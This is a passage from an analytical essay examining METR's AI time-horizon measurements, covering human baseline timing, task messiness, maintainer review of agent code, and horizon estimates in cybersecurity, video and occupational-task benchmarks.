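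METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners had spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. For someone on $80 an hour, and a task that takes four hours on average, the scheme works out as follows:

| Result | Total pay | Pay per hour |
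|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 3 hours, fastest of all | $720 | $240 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours, not fastest | $480 | $120 |
| Succeeds in 6 hours, not fastest | $640 | $107 |
| Gives up after 1 hour | $80 | $80 |

Witkin finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour when the purpose is to measure how long they take. Someone with no chance of being fastest earned $160 more by taking six hours instead of four, but they earned less per hour, so working slowly paid off only if they had no other task to move on to. Kwa and colleagues worried about the opposite behaviour. They wanted as many successful attempts as possible, and they think their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so that they could start a more promising task.

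These incentives push the human times in opposite directions. Slow work lengthens them, while giving up shortens them, since METR averages only the successful attempts. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues expect that the times for those tasks are too short. They left out the failures partly because collecting enough attempts to relate time to success for every task would have been impractical, and partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of expertise in the field. (ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts counts all of these as evidence that the task was long.)

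### Times that nobody measured

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), researchers sometimes consult an expert to estimate how long a task takes people when nobody has attempted or completed it. Kwa and colleagues based such estimates partly on similar tasks and partly on trial runs that METR had used, without strict timing, to check that a task was possible.

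As the suite grew, the share of its longest tasks with measured human times fell. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and for 5 of 31 in TH1.1. Some of those five may not be completion times, since TH1.1 contains five RE-Bench problems that METR lists at eight hours because that was the time limit.

Kwa and colleagues compared estimated times with measured ones when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. The benchmark's makers had asked annotators how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors tried six of the tasks. The four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours.

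The estimates were therefore about right for the long tasks and several times too short for the easy ones, at least for an outsider. Weaker models pass mainly easy tasks, so their horizons came out too low and the trend too steep. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' estimates explain part of this difference. Six tasks are a very small sample, but they show how errors in the estimates for only the easy tasks can distort the doubling time. In TH1.1, the estimates are concentrated among the long tasks.

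### A small sample from one network

Witkin mainly objects that nobody can generalise from around three people per task, all recruited from the same social network, to how long software engineers take. He calls this "unscientific in the extreme" and points out that social scientists have sampling rules to prevent it.

He is right if a two-hour task is supposed to be one that takes the average engineer two hours. METR has no sample of average engineers. It describes its contractors as skilled professionals with about five years of experience, most of them from top-100 universities. But a forecast doesn't need human times that represent the average engineer, because a difference in speed shared by everyone in METR's network changes the level of the trend but not its slope.

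The small number of people per task is also less harmful than it looks, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out over a large suite. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only tasks with at least two timings, first taking the fastest time for each and then the slowest. They also tried using only the baseliners whose abilities they trusted most, and report that the results were largely robust to these changes. But none of these checks can detect a bias shared by the whole network, and a shared bias that grows with task length would change the slope.

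Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the tasks in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the first suite. Eleven of those families consist of tasks with public solutions, and ten more consist of tasks that are public without their solutions. METR later found a smaller share in TH1.1, where 28 of 157 HCAST tasks have public solutions. Leaving out the public tasks changed most horizons only slightly.

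### Whether time measures difficulty

Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis argue that human time would be a poor measure even if METR timed everyone perfectly. The time it takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, while the time it takes to answer a question depends on the reasoning involved, the person's knowledge and the tools at hand. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. Marcus and Davis don't believe an AI's success rate could track such a mixture of factors with any precision. They think one could put together two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both, which would make METR's figure of four minutes for GPT-4 arbitrary.

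On METR's suite, however, models do succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's paper, found a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of a task's human time and the average success rate of all models on it. The average correlation between one model's results and another's was only 0.73. This comparison slightly favors human time, since averaging over many models removes much of the noise in any single model's results. The very short tasks also strengthen the correlation, but even without them human time explains about half the variation in success, far more than one would expect from an arbitrary measure.

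Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for models. After Kwa and colleagues removed the effect of task length, different models' results still had an average correlation of 0.40, so the same tasks tend to be unexpectedly hard for different models. A suite built only from the tasks near GPT-5's horizon that it always passes, or only from those it always fails, would give a very different horizon, much as Marcus and Davis say.

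METR ran something like their experiment when it revised its suite, adding 73 tasks and removing 15. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, a factor of 2.4, and METR reports smaller changes for the other models it re-tested. These changes are much smaller than the 40-fold gap between 30 seconds and 20 minutes, but METR drew both suites from the same source, and someone trying to create a gap could surely create a larger one. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

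*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) also has a rule for identifying benchmarks where human time is a poor guide to difficulty. It leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, the odds of failure rise by less than a factor of 1.28 each time human time doubles. The average factor on METR's own suite is about 1.8. So METR accepts that time measures difficulty only for some collections of tasks, and it can check which ones. METR's rule against tasks that people could split up also excludes the word-counting example. However, a horizon in minutes still depends on the mix of tasks, as Kwa and colleagues agree, which makes a single horizon harder to interpret than a trend measured on a fixed suite.

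*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) questions whether time can serve as a common unit of difficulty for tasks that are hard for different reasons, such as needing physical energy, computation, persuasion or scientific insight. This is a separate objection, which the correlations do not answer. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. As a sanity check, the essay adds that if horizons measured agency in general, they should help to describe how people differ, but nobody would explain Isaac Newton's productivity by the length of his horizon.

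A commenter replied that AI systems may have different limits from people. Working memory, for instance, explains a lot about differences in human ability, but it might explain almost nothing about differences among aliens who all had vast memories. The author agreed that a measure of AI need not apply to humans, but thought it useful to check whether it does, because nearly all our evidence about capable agents comes from humans. Another commenter compared the METR trend to scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as developers train it with more data and computing power. People rely on scaling laws even though they aren't derived from first principles either. The author answered that scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that it's unclear what even they imply about when transformative AI will arrive.

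The disagreement is about how the tasks in the suite relate to the abilities that people want to forecast. The essay grants that a strange measure can still predict well, but argues that there is little reason to think that fixing bugs and inventing a new machine-learning architecture lie on one continuum of skill. METR's correlations cover only tasks that take up to 30 hours and that a program can score. They support the forecast that agents will do longer tasks of the same kind, but give much weaker support to the claim that an agent with a one-month horizon will make scientific discoveries.

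### Outsiders and insiders

The human times also depend on how much people know about the work before they start. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts lack. A software maintainer, for example, remembers past bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR chose low-context tasks to compare agents and humans fairly.

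tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that this makes the comparison fair but irrelevant. Most software development needs a lot of context, and the people whose jobs are in question have it. On this view, METR should have given its baseliners more context instead of designing tasks that need little.

METR measured the difference context makes in a small experiment on its own repository, the store of code for its time-horizon analysis. It took five real issues that its staff had to fix anyway, split one of them in two, and recorded how long the maintainers needed. It then gave some of them to its outside contractors. Four comparisons resulted, and the maintainers graded the work from 0 to 1:

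| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: error caused by a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 min |
| 8: change to a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9, second part (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 | 64 min |
| 11: simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 88 min |

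Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio, from issue 8, is probably too low, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could use it.

If the ratios of 5 to 18 hold, an issue that METR would rate at eight hours, because an outsider needs that long, would take an insider between 27 and 96 minutes. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would then have a 50% chance of completing work that takes an employee that long. Dividing every horizon on the trend by 5 would delay milestones by 7 months if the doubling time is 89 days and by 16 months if it is 207 days. Dividing by 18 would delay them by 12 and 28 months, respectively.

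But the last column of the table shows that the contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers on every issue, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed time for learning the code than a multiple of the work. If it is fixed, a task that takes an outsider eight hours would still take an insider six and a half to seven. The SWE-bench comparison is consistent with this, since outsiders took far longer than the annotators' estimates on the easy tasks and about as long on the two harder ones. Four issues are too few to be sure, and learning the code at a large company takes much longer than 90 minutes. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute anything of value. Still, applying the factor of 5 to 18 to long tasks would require more evidence, and there is even less reason to apply it to METR's test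 tasks, which have no insiders.

METR ran three agents on the same issues, based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They did worse than the maintainers' times would predict and about as well as the contractors' times would predict. On issue 11, a five-minute job for a maintainer, they failed in all 30 runs. These results support METR's advice to read a horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. However, contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, asking questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data), while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. The agents' performance may therefore stop matching the contractors' times as agents improve.

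Short tasks for insiders also leave little time to save. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review one attempted solution. If a job takes the maintainer five minutes, and the agent succeeds half the time, the maintainer spends an average of seven minutes on reviews for each success. (Easy issues generally took less time to review than the average, so the true figure for such a job is probably lower.)

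### If the baseliners were too weak

The objections so far mostly imply that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do in a job. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues the reverse, starting from the baseliners' poor results. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the baseliners as to agents, the humans' 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although one might expect about eight, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was already longer than the humans'.

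This is why the post uses the point where the agent's and the baseliners' success curves cross. In the notation of METR's curve, it lies where

log₂(t) = (a of the agent − a of the humans) / (b of the agent − b of the humans)

The agents have a higher a, so they are better on short tasks, but they also have a higher b, so their success falls faster as tasks get longer. The humans are more reliable beyond the crossing point, which for GPT-5 was at 4.5 hours, about twice its METR horizon. As an agent's b falls towards the humans', the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. The agent is then more reliable than the baseliners at any length. According to the post, this is a more sensible target than 50% success on month-long tasks, because METR's human curve, extended that far, gives people a success rate of only about 3%.

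Kwa and colleagues consider the humans' 1.5 hours artificially low because of the payment scheme. The post tests how much this matters by assuming better-motivated people, and projects when AI will overtake them at every length:

| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Projected date |
|---|---|
| 22% (from METR's fitted curve) | September 2026 |
| 50% | December 2026 |
| 80% | April 2027 |

The dates move by only seven months, mainly because the post fits a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The choice of curve matters more than the choice of humans. With an exponential, there is no date by which AI overtakes people on tasks of every length, and extending the trend in b alone gives a date around 2029. The post also warns that the statistical case for the hyperbola depends on which models are included.

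The horizon of an individual model is far less stable than the dates. Claude Opus 4.5's b was almost as low as the baseliners', and the post's author calculated a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for the model. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point would drop to 36 minutes. The author took neither figure literally and concluded that METR needs better human baselines.

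## Tests on messy and hard-to-score work

Better baselines would give METR more accurate human times, but a program would still have to be able to score every task. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from real work:

- Code does all the scoring. Solutions have to fit a fixed format, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.
- No task involves other autonomous agents, so strategy, coordination and guessing what somebody else will do matter less than they do in a job.
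- Few tasks make the agent ration anything scarce.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake in the way that one blunder can lose a chess game. METR avoided such tasks partly to keep down the cost of human baselines.
- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the agent changes them.

Witkin quotes this list to argue that METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Naam thinks the need for mechanical scoring biases benchmarks in general towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. METR's staff partly agree. In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that the differences cast doubt on whether the rapid gains on their suite would carry over to real tasks.

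METR looked for messiness in its own task suite to test whether messiness affects only the level of the time-horizon trend or also its slope.

### Scoring tasks for messiness

Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 properties that METR expected to be common in real work and hard for agents. For example, they checked whether an early mistake could permanently lower the score, and whether the agent had to check its answer without help, could easily confuse the effects of its own actions with something else, or had to meet requirements that the instructions didn't state. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has.

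The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. Doubling a task's length lowers the average success rate by 7 to 8 points, about the same drop as for one more messy feature.

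A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A research paper would be 5.8 to 11.8 points messier than the average task in the suite. At about one doubling per point, agents would find it as hard as an average task 6 to 13 doublings longer. If that penalty never changed, agents would reach a given success rate on paper-writing later than on suite tasks of the same length, by the following amounts:

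| Messiness of the work | Equivalent doublings | Delay at an 89-day doubling time | Delay at 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 16 | about 6 | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 15 out of 16 | about 13 | 3 years | 7 years |

So messiness could delay a forecast by several years without changing the slope at all.

These figures are probably too high. They come from extending a straight line well past the messiest task in the data, and Kwa and colleagues offered that line only as a rough summary. METR also picked the 16 properties partly because they seemed hard for the models of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect the scores to exaggerate the effect of messiness, and to predict performance less well for much older or newer models.

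In one small experiment, o1 did better on a messier version of a task, the opposite of what METR expected. The original HCAST task asks for a fact buried in a folder of research papers. For the messier version, METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and no longer said which paper to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the term "AR report", which was in the instructions, found nothing because the paper used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely. METR made only about a hundred runs, so chance could explain much of the difference, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that what confuses people also confuses agents.

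### The reply from the slope

METR's main reply to the messiness objection is that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group and followed both from January 2023 to May 2025. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in each group. The researchers found no plateau in the messier group and no sign of much slower progress.

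If that held for real work, messiness would affect only the level of the trend. But the reply rests on very few long, messy tasks. The 40-point figure comes from tasks of less than an hour, and Kwa and colleagues note that very few short tasks have high messiness scores. The messier short tasks are therefore only slightly messy. Longer tasks tend to be messier, but the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, including the clean ones.

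Agents also rarely succeeded on the longest tasks, which makes a slope hard to measure. GPT-4 never reached the human standard on the RE-Bench problems. No model METR tested reached it in more than 11% of attempts until OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and o3 reached it in 40%. Almost all of the rise comes from these two models at the end of the period, so it gives little idea of a trend.

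The other problem is that both groups consist of tasks scored by code, which a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't solve. One of the 16 properties is that a task's scoring isn't purely automatic, but a suite made for automatic scoring can hardly vary in that respect. The comparison can show that agents improved on tasks with awkward features and an automatic check, but not how fast they improved on tasks without such a check, which is the difference Witkin and Naam care most about.

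Kwa and colleagues designed their experiments to detect large differences in trend, and they don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks AI would have to do to replace a software engineer.

### What people say about agents' work

The alternative to automatic scoring is to ask a person whether the work is any good. METR did this on a small scale for its first paper, with the issues from its own code repository that it used to compare maintainers and contractors. It did not select these issues for being easy to check automatically. Maintainers reviewed each solution as they would a colleague's. They gave 1 if they could merge it into the project unchanged and 0.75 if they had only minor quibbles. A solution that needed small changes before they could merge it got 0.25, and one that needed a fundamental rewrite got 0. The average scores were:

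| Issue | Maintainer's own time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents failed completely on the three issues that took a maintainer 20 minutes or more. METR's success curves predict roughly this result from the contractors' longer times. In this tiny sample, lack of context can therefore explain the agents' failures, and there is no clear sign that they did even worse because a person graded the work.

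METR later ran two studies of whether code that passes automatic tests would also satisfy a reviewer. In 2025, it compared test results with a review of whether the code was fit to merge, and found that code could pass the tests and still not be ready to use. In 2026, it asked maintainers to judge agents' solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source projects, and found that they would have rejected about half.

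The effect of a 50% rejection rate on a time horizon depends on how the rejections are distributed across tasks. On the curve fitted earlier, GPT-5 passes half of the tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes. If reviewers reject half of those passes, the success rate at that length falls to 25%, and the log-odds fall by 1.10. If the log-odds fall by the same amount at every length, the 50% horizon drops by a factor of 3.8, to 36 minutes. Every milestone then comes 6 months later with a doubling time of 89 days, or 13 months later with one of 207 days.

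But if reviewers reject half of the passing solutions at every task length, even for the easiest tasks, the agent has at most a 50% chance of producing an acceptable solution to any kind of task, so it has no 50% horizon. The first assumption seems closer to the truth, since there is less to get wrong in a one-line fix, but a single average rejection rate is not enough to confirm this.

Reviewers also send back work by people. One of the four contractors' solutions to METR's own issues scored only 0.25, so a maintainer would have asked for changes. In ordinary software development, the author then makes those changes, and an agent could often do the same. Work can be rejected for anything from a misunderstanding of the whole problem to a missing comment, and these leave very different amounts of work for a human.

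Human review is slow and needs reviewers who know the project, which helps explain why benchmarks avoid it. When METR had several people score the same solutions to its internal issues, the maintainers' scores correlated with one another at about 0.9, while those of contractors, who are easier to hire, correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6.

Reviewers have judged some newer models more favourably. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, the project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to it, although many were not very original. He praised one optimisation by GPT-5.5.

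The contest is scored automatically by training time, but finding an improvement takes research judgment, and the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each 1% takes a person 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. By that estimate, Opus 4.8's contribution was worth about 24 hours of human work. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000, which at that rate would pay people for an improvement of about 4%. Within a few model generations, the agents went from contributing nothing to making a useful but expensive contribution.

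### The judgment tasks of November 2026

METR began to test research judgment more directly in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues wanted evidence about how much public models could speed up AI research, and they included tasks in which the hard part is deciding what is worth doing.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is close to a real job, since those researchers design evaluations themselves and would have to use the results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

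Those two statements are consistent if METR still wouldn't use a borderline design, but the first suggests that agents can't do this work, while the second suggests that they got a good deal better at it in a year and are now close to an acceptable standard. Someone forecasting research automation should give more weight to the second, because it includes a change over time. It still doesn't give a rate of growth, since nobody knows how far "clearly below" is from "borderline", or how far "borderline" is from good.

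In another task, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This skill is relevant to research automation because researchers constantly have to decide which of several plausible arguments is best, usually before any result can settle the matter.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He also thought a fuller understanding needed much more work. The tests covered two kinds of task, and one organisation's staff assessed the results, which is a narrow basis for a claim about judgment in general.

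### Why a missing check might slow progress

The way companies train their models gives a reason to expect slower progress where success is hard to score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This requires a very large number of rewards, so they have to be inexpensive, quick and mostly correct. A program that runs tests on code or checks the answer to a mathematics problem can produce such rewards. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example of a task that does not meet these conditions, because its success is ill-defined and slow to confirm.

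Tasks that METR can score automatically are therefore also tasks that companies can train on. If such training caused much of the recent growth in time horizons, the suite measures progress where it is fastest. Kwa and colleagues themselves suggest that such training may explain the faster growth since 2024. This gives critics a reason to expect time horizons to grow more slowly on work that is hard to score, and not just to be shorter, which is all that the list of five differences would lead them to expect.

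METR's early transcripts fit this account. Contractors and staff who read them found that agents often couldn't tell whether a solution was correct when they had no cheap way to check it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when each look at its behaviour was costly. METR also sorted samples of failed runs by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
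|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up early or submitted without proper checks | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The newer model, o1, had largely stopped repeating failed actions, which often produce an error message. Half of its failures came from stopping before the work was finished, which it had to notice for itself. The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because o1 failed on harder tasks, and both models are now old.

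METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) provides a more recent contrast between agents' performance on a benchmark and on open-ended challenges. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR developed with Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. They can complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks. METR also set agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from breaking into its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did significantly worse on those that required strategic judgment, stealth or a model of what an adversary would do.

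Recreating a program is long work, but the original program defines what a correct copy must do. When the goal is that clear, length alone evidently does not stop agents. The open-ended challenges differ from MirrorCode in many other ways, so the contrast does not prove that the lack of such a check causes agents' weakness on them.

Training on checkable tasks might also make models better at other work. A model that learns to plan, test its assumptions and recover from errors can use those habits elsewhere, and the improvement on METR's messier tasks is some evidence that this happens. Companies can also use people or other models to grade work that a program cannot. People are expensive, however, and METR's philosophy task is relevant to using models instead, because a model that judges arguments worse than people do is a poor source of rewards for learning to argue well.

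### A gap, a lag or a slower slope

If AI time horizons on messy work are shorter than those on METR's suite by a constant factor, and both double at the same steady rate, then messy work lags the suite by a constant number of months. As long as the factor stays the same, the lag changes only if the growth rate does.

If the time horizon on messy work always trails the horizon on the test suite by one year, it is shorter by a factor of 3.4 when horizons double every 207 days and by a factor of 17 when they double every 89 days. A speed-up on the suite would therefore increase this ratio for a while, even if messy work later sped up just as much. A gap that widens over a short period may mean that horizons on messy work are growing at a slower rate, or it may reflect a constant lag during a period of acceleration. A slower rate would keep pushing the forecast back, while a constant lag would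 delay it by only a year.

The messiness scores, the maintainers' rejections and the open-ended challenges are strong evidence of some gap between performance on messy work and on cleanly scored tasks, and METR doesn't dispute it. Models seem unlikely to be permanently unable to do messy work, because newer ones have made progress on the speedrun and in designing evaluations. There is much weaker evidence on whether progress on messy work follows the same trend with a delay or is slower. The best comparison of growth rates ended in May 2025 and used only automatically scored tasks. The argument from training gives a good reason to expect slower growth, but no estimate of how much slower.

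To find out, the same reviewers would have to grade several generations of models on the same messy tasks, without knowing which model did the work. This would be expensive, and the reviewers' standards might rise as they got used to better work. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

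## Time horizons outside software

Most of the work that forecasters expect AI to take over is in fields that METR's task suite doesn't cover. METR points out that the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks barely test the skills those jobs require. So anyone who extends the METR chart to intellectual work in general assumes that time horizons are a meaningful measure in other fields and are growing there too.

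Several groups have tried to measure time horizons on tasks outside software. In fields similar to software, they found that time horizons grew at about the same pace as in software. In less similar fields, tasks that take people longer were often hardly any harder for AI, and in those cases a time horizon is not very informative.

### Nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments on most of them. For each benchmark, it needed published scores for many models and a rough estimate of how long the tasks take people. Some benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to determine both constants of METR's curve. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite (a b of about 0.6) and found the horizon that would produce the published score.

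The best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own suite, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

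Differences in growth rate matter more to a forecast than differences in level. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling, which fits METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. But if two fields both start from a one-hour horizon, reaching one working month takes 7.4 doublings, which is two and a half years for a field that doubles every four months and more than 12 years for one that doubles every 20. A job that needs several skills can't be fully automated until AI masters the slowest of them to improve. METR had few fields with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such fields tend to catch up.

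The human times behind these estimates are much rougher than those in METR's own suite. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions for one set of contest problems, and for competitive programming he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. The driving estimate comes from users' reports of how far Tesla's software went before a person took over, and people may switch it on only where they trust it. METR thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the 20-month estimate may describe Tesla's software better than automated driving in general.

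People tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to acquire, and METR says this could bias its sample towards fast-moving fields.

### Cybersecurity and odd machine-learning problems

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons since late 2024.

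This is good support for METR's slope, since the tasks, the timings and the testers were all different. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because breaking into computers is close to software engineering and METR's suite already includes some hacking tasks.

AISI's suite then became too easy. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, partly because they otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI also has harder tests that use simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke through its hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That is a large jump between models,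 but AISI had only two such networks when it calculated its horizons and didn't use them for the trend.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape among scattered points. The benchmark's author had no money to time people, so he or she used four language models to generate guesses of how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on each problem. Based on those guesses, the 50% horizon rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months.

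The 38-hour figure deserves little trust. The four models' guesses sometimes differed from one another by more than a factor of ten. The author also made guesses for three of the problems before seeing the models' guesses, and these were three to eight times lower. Rescaling all the estimates to match the author's guesses brings the horizons close to METR's and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, so the growth trend holds even if the horizons themselves are badly overestimated.

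The fit also forces success to fall as human time rises, so it could not have shown whether longer problems are harder. The author did find a hint that human time doesn't capture difficulty, since GPT-5 had shorter horizons at the high score thresholds than at the low ones. A short program that depends on one brilliant idea may take a person as long to write as a lot of routine code, and AI presumably has a huge advantage on the routine code.

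### When longer tasks are not harder

METR calculates the 50% horizon as 2 to the power a/b. If success barely depends on how long a task takes humans, the slope b is close to zero. The horizon then becomes enormous for a model that succeeds slightly more than half the time on short tasks, and tiny for one that succeeds slightly less than half the time.

Questions about videos can produce odd results. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If one minute and 45 minutes are typical lengths for the two groups, b is about 0.14, and the curve reaches 50% at about 27 hours. That is implausibly long as an estimate of how much human work this 2024 model could do.

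METR checked whether long stretches of irrelevant footage explained this. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter to the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video usually needs no more steps than one about a short video.

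These results don't quite show that human time fails, because the length of a video isn't the time a person needs. Somebody with a player can skip to the right scene. The same goes for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, on which the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to what a job paid. A better test needs tasks with human times attached, from many kinds of work. (METR's own suite includes a range, from 2 to 30 minutes, in which Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly affects difficulty.)

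### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ran the largest test of this kind. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 identified 11,768 of 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. The excluded tasks were mostly physical work. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words for the remaining tasks, each containing all the information needed for an answer. The published data cover 6,648 tasks.

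For each scenario, the researchers recruited someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation. That person confirmed that the scenario was realistic and representative, then rated answers from five of 41 language models on a scale of 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough for a manager to use unedited, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The same person also estimated how long the task takes.

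Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Human time made little difference. A task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. The table compares the published curve for a score of at least 7 with the curve for GPT-5 on METR's suite worked out earlier:

| Human time | GPT-5 on METR's suite | All 41 models in the worker survey |
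|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 57% |
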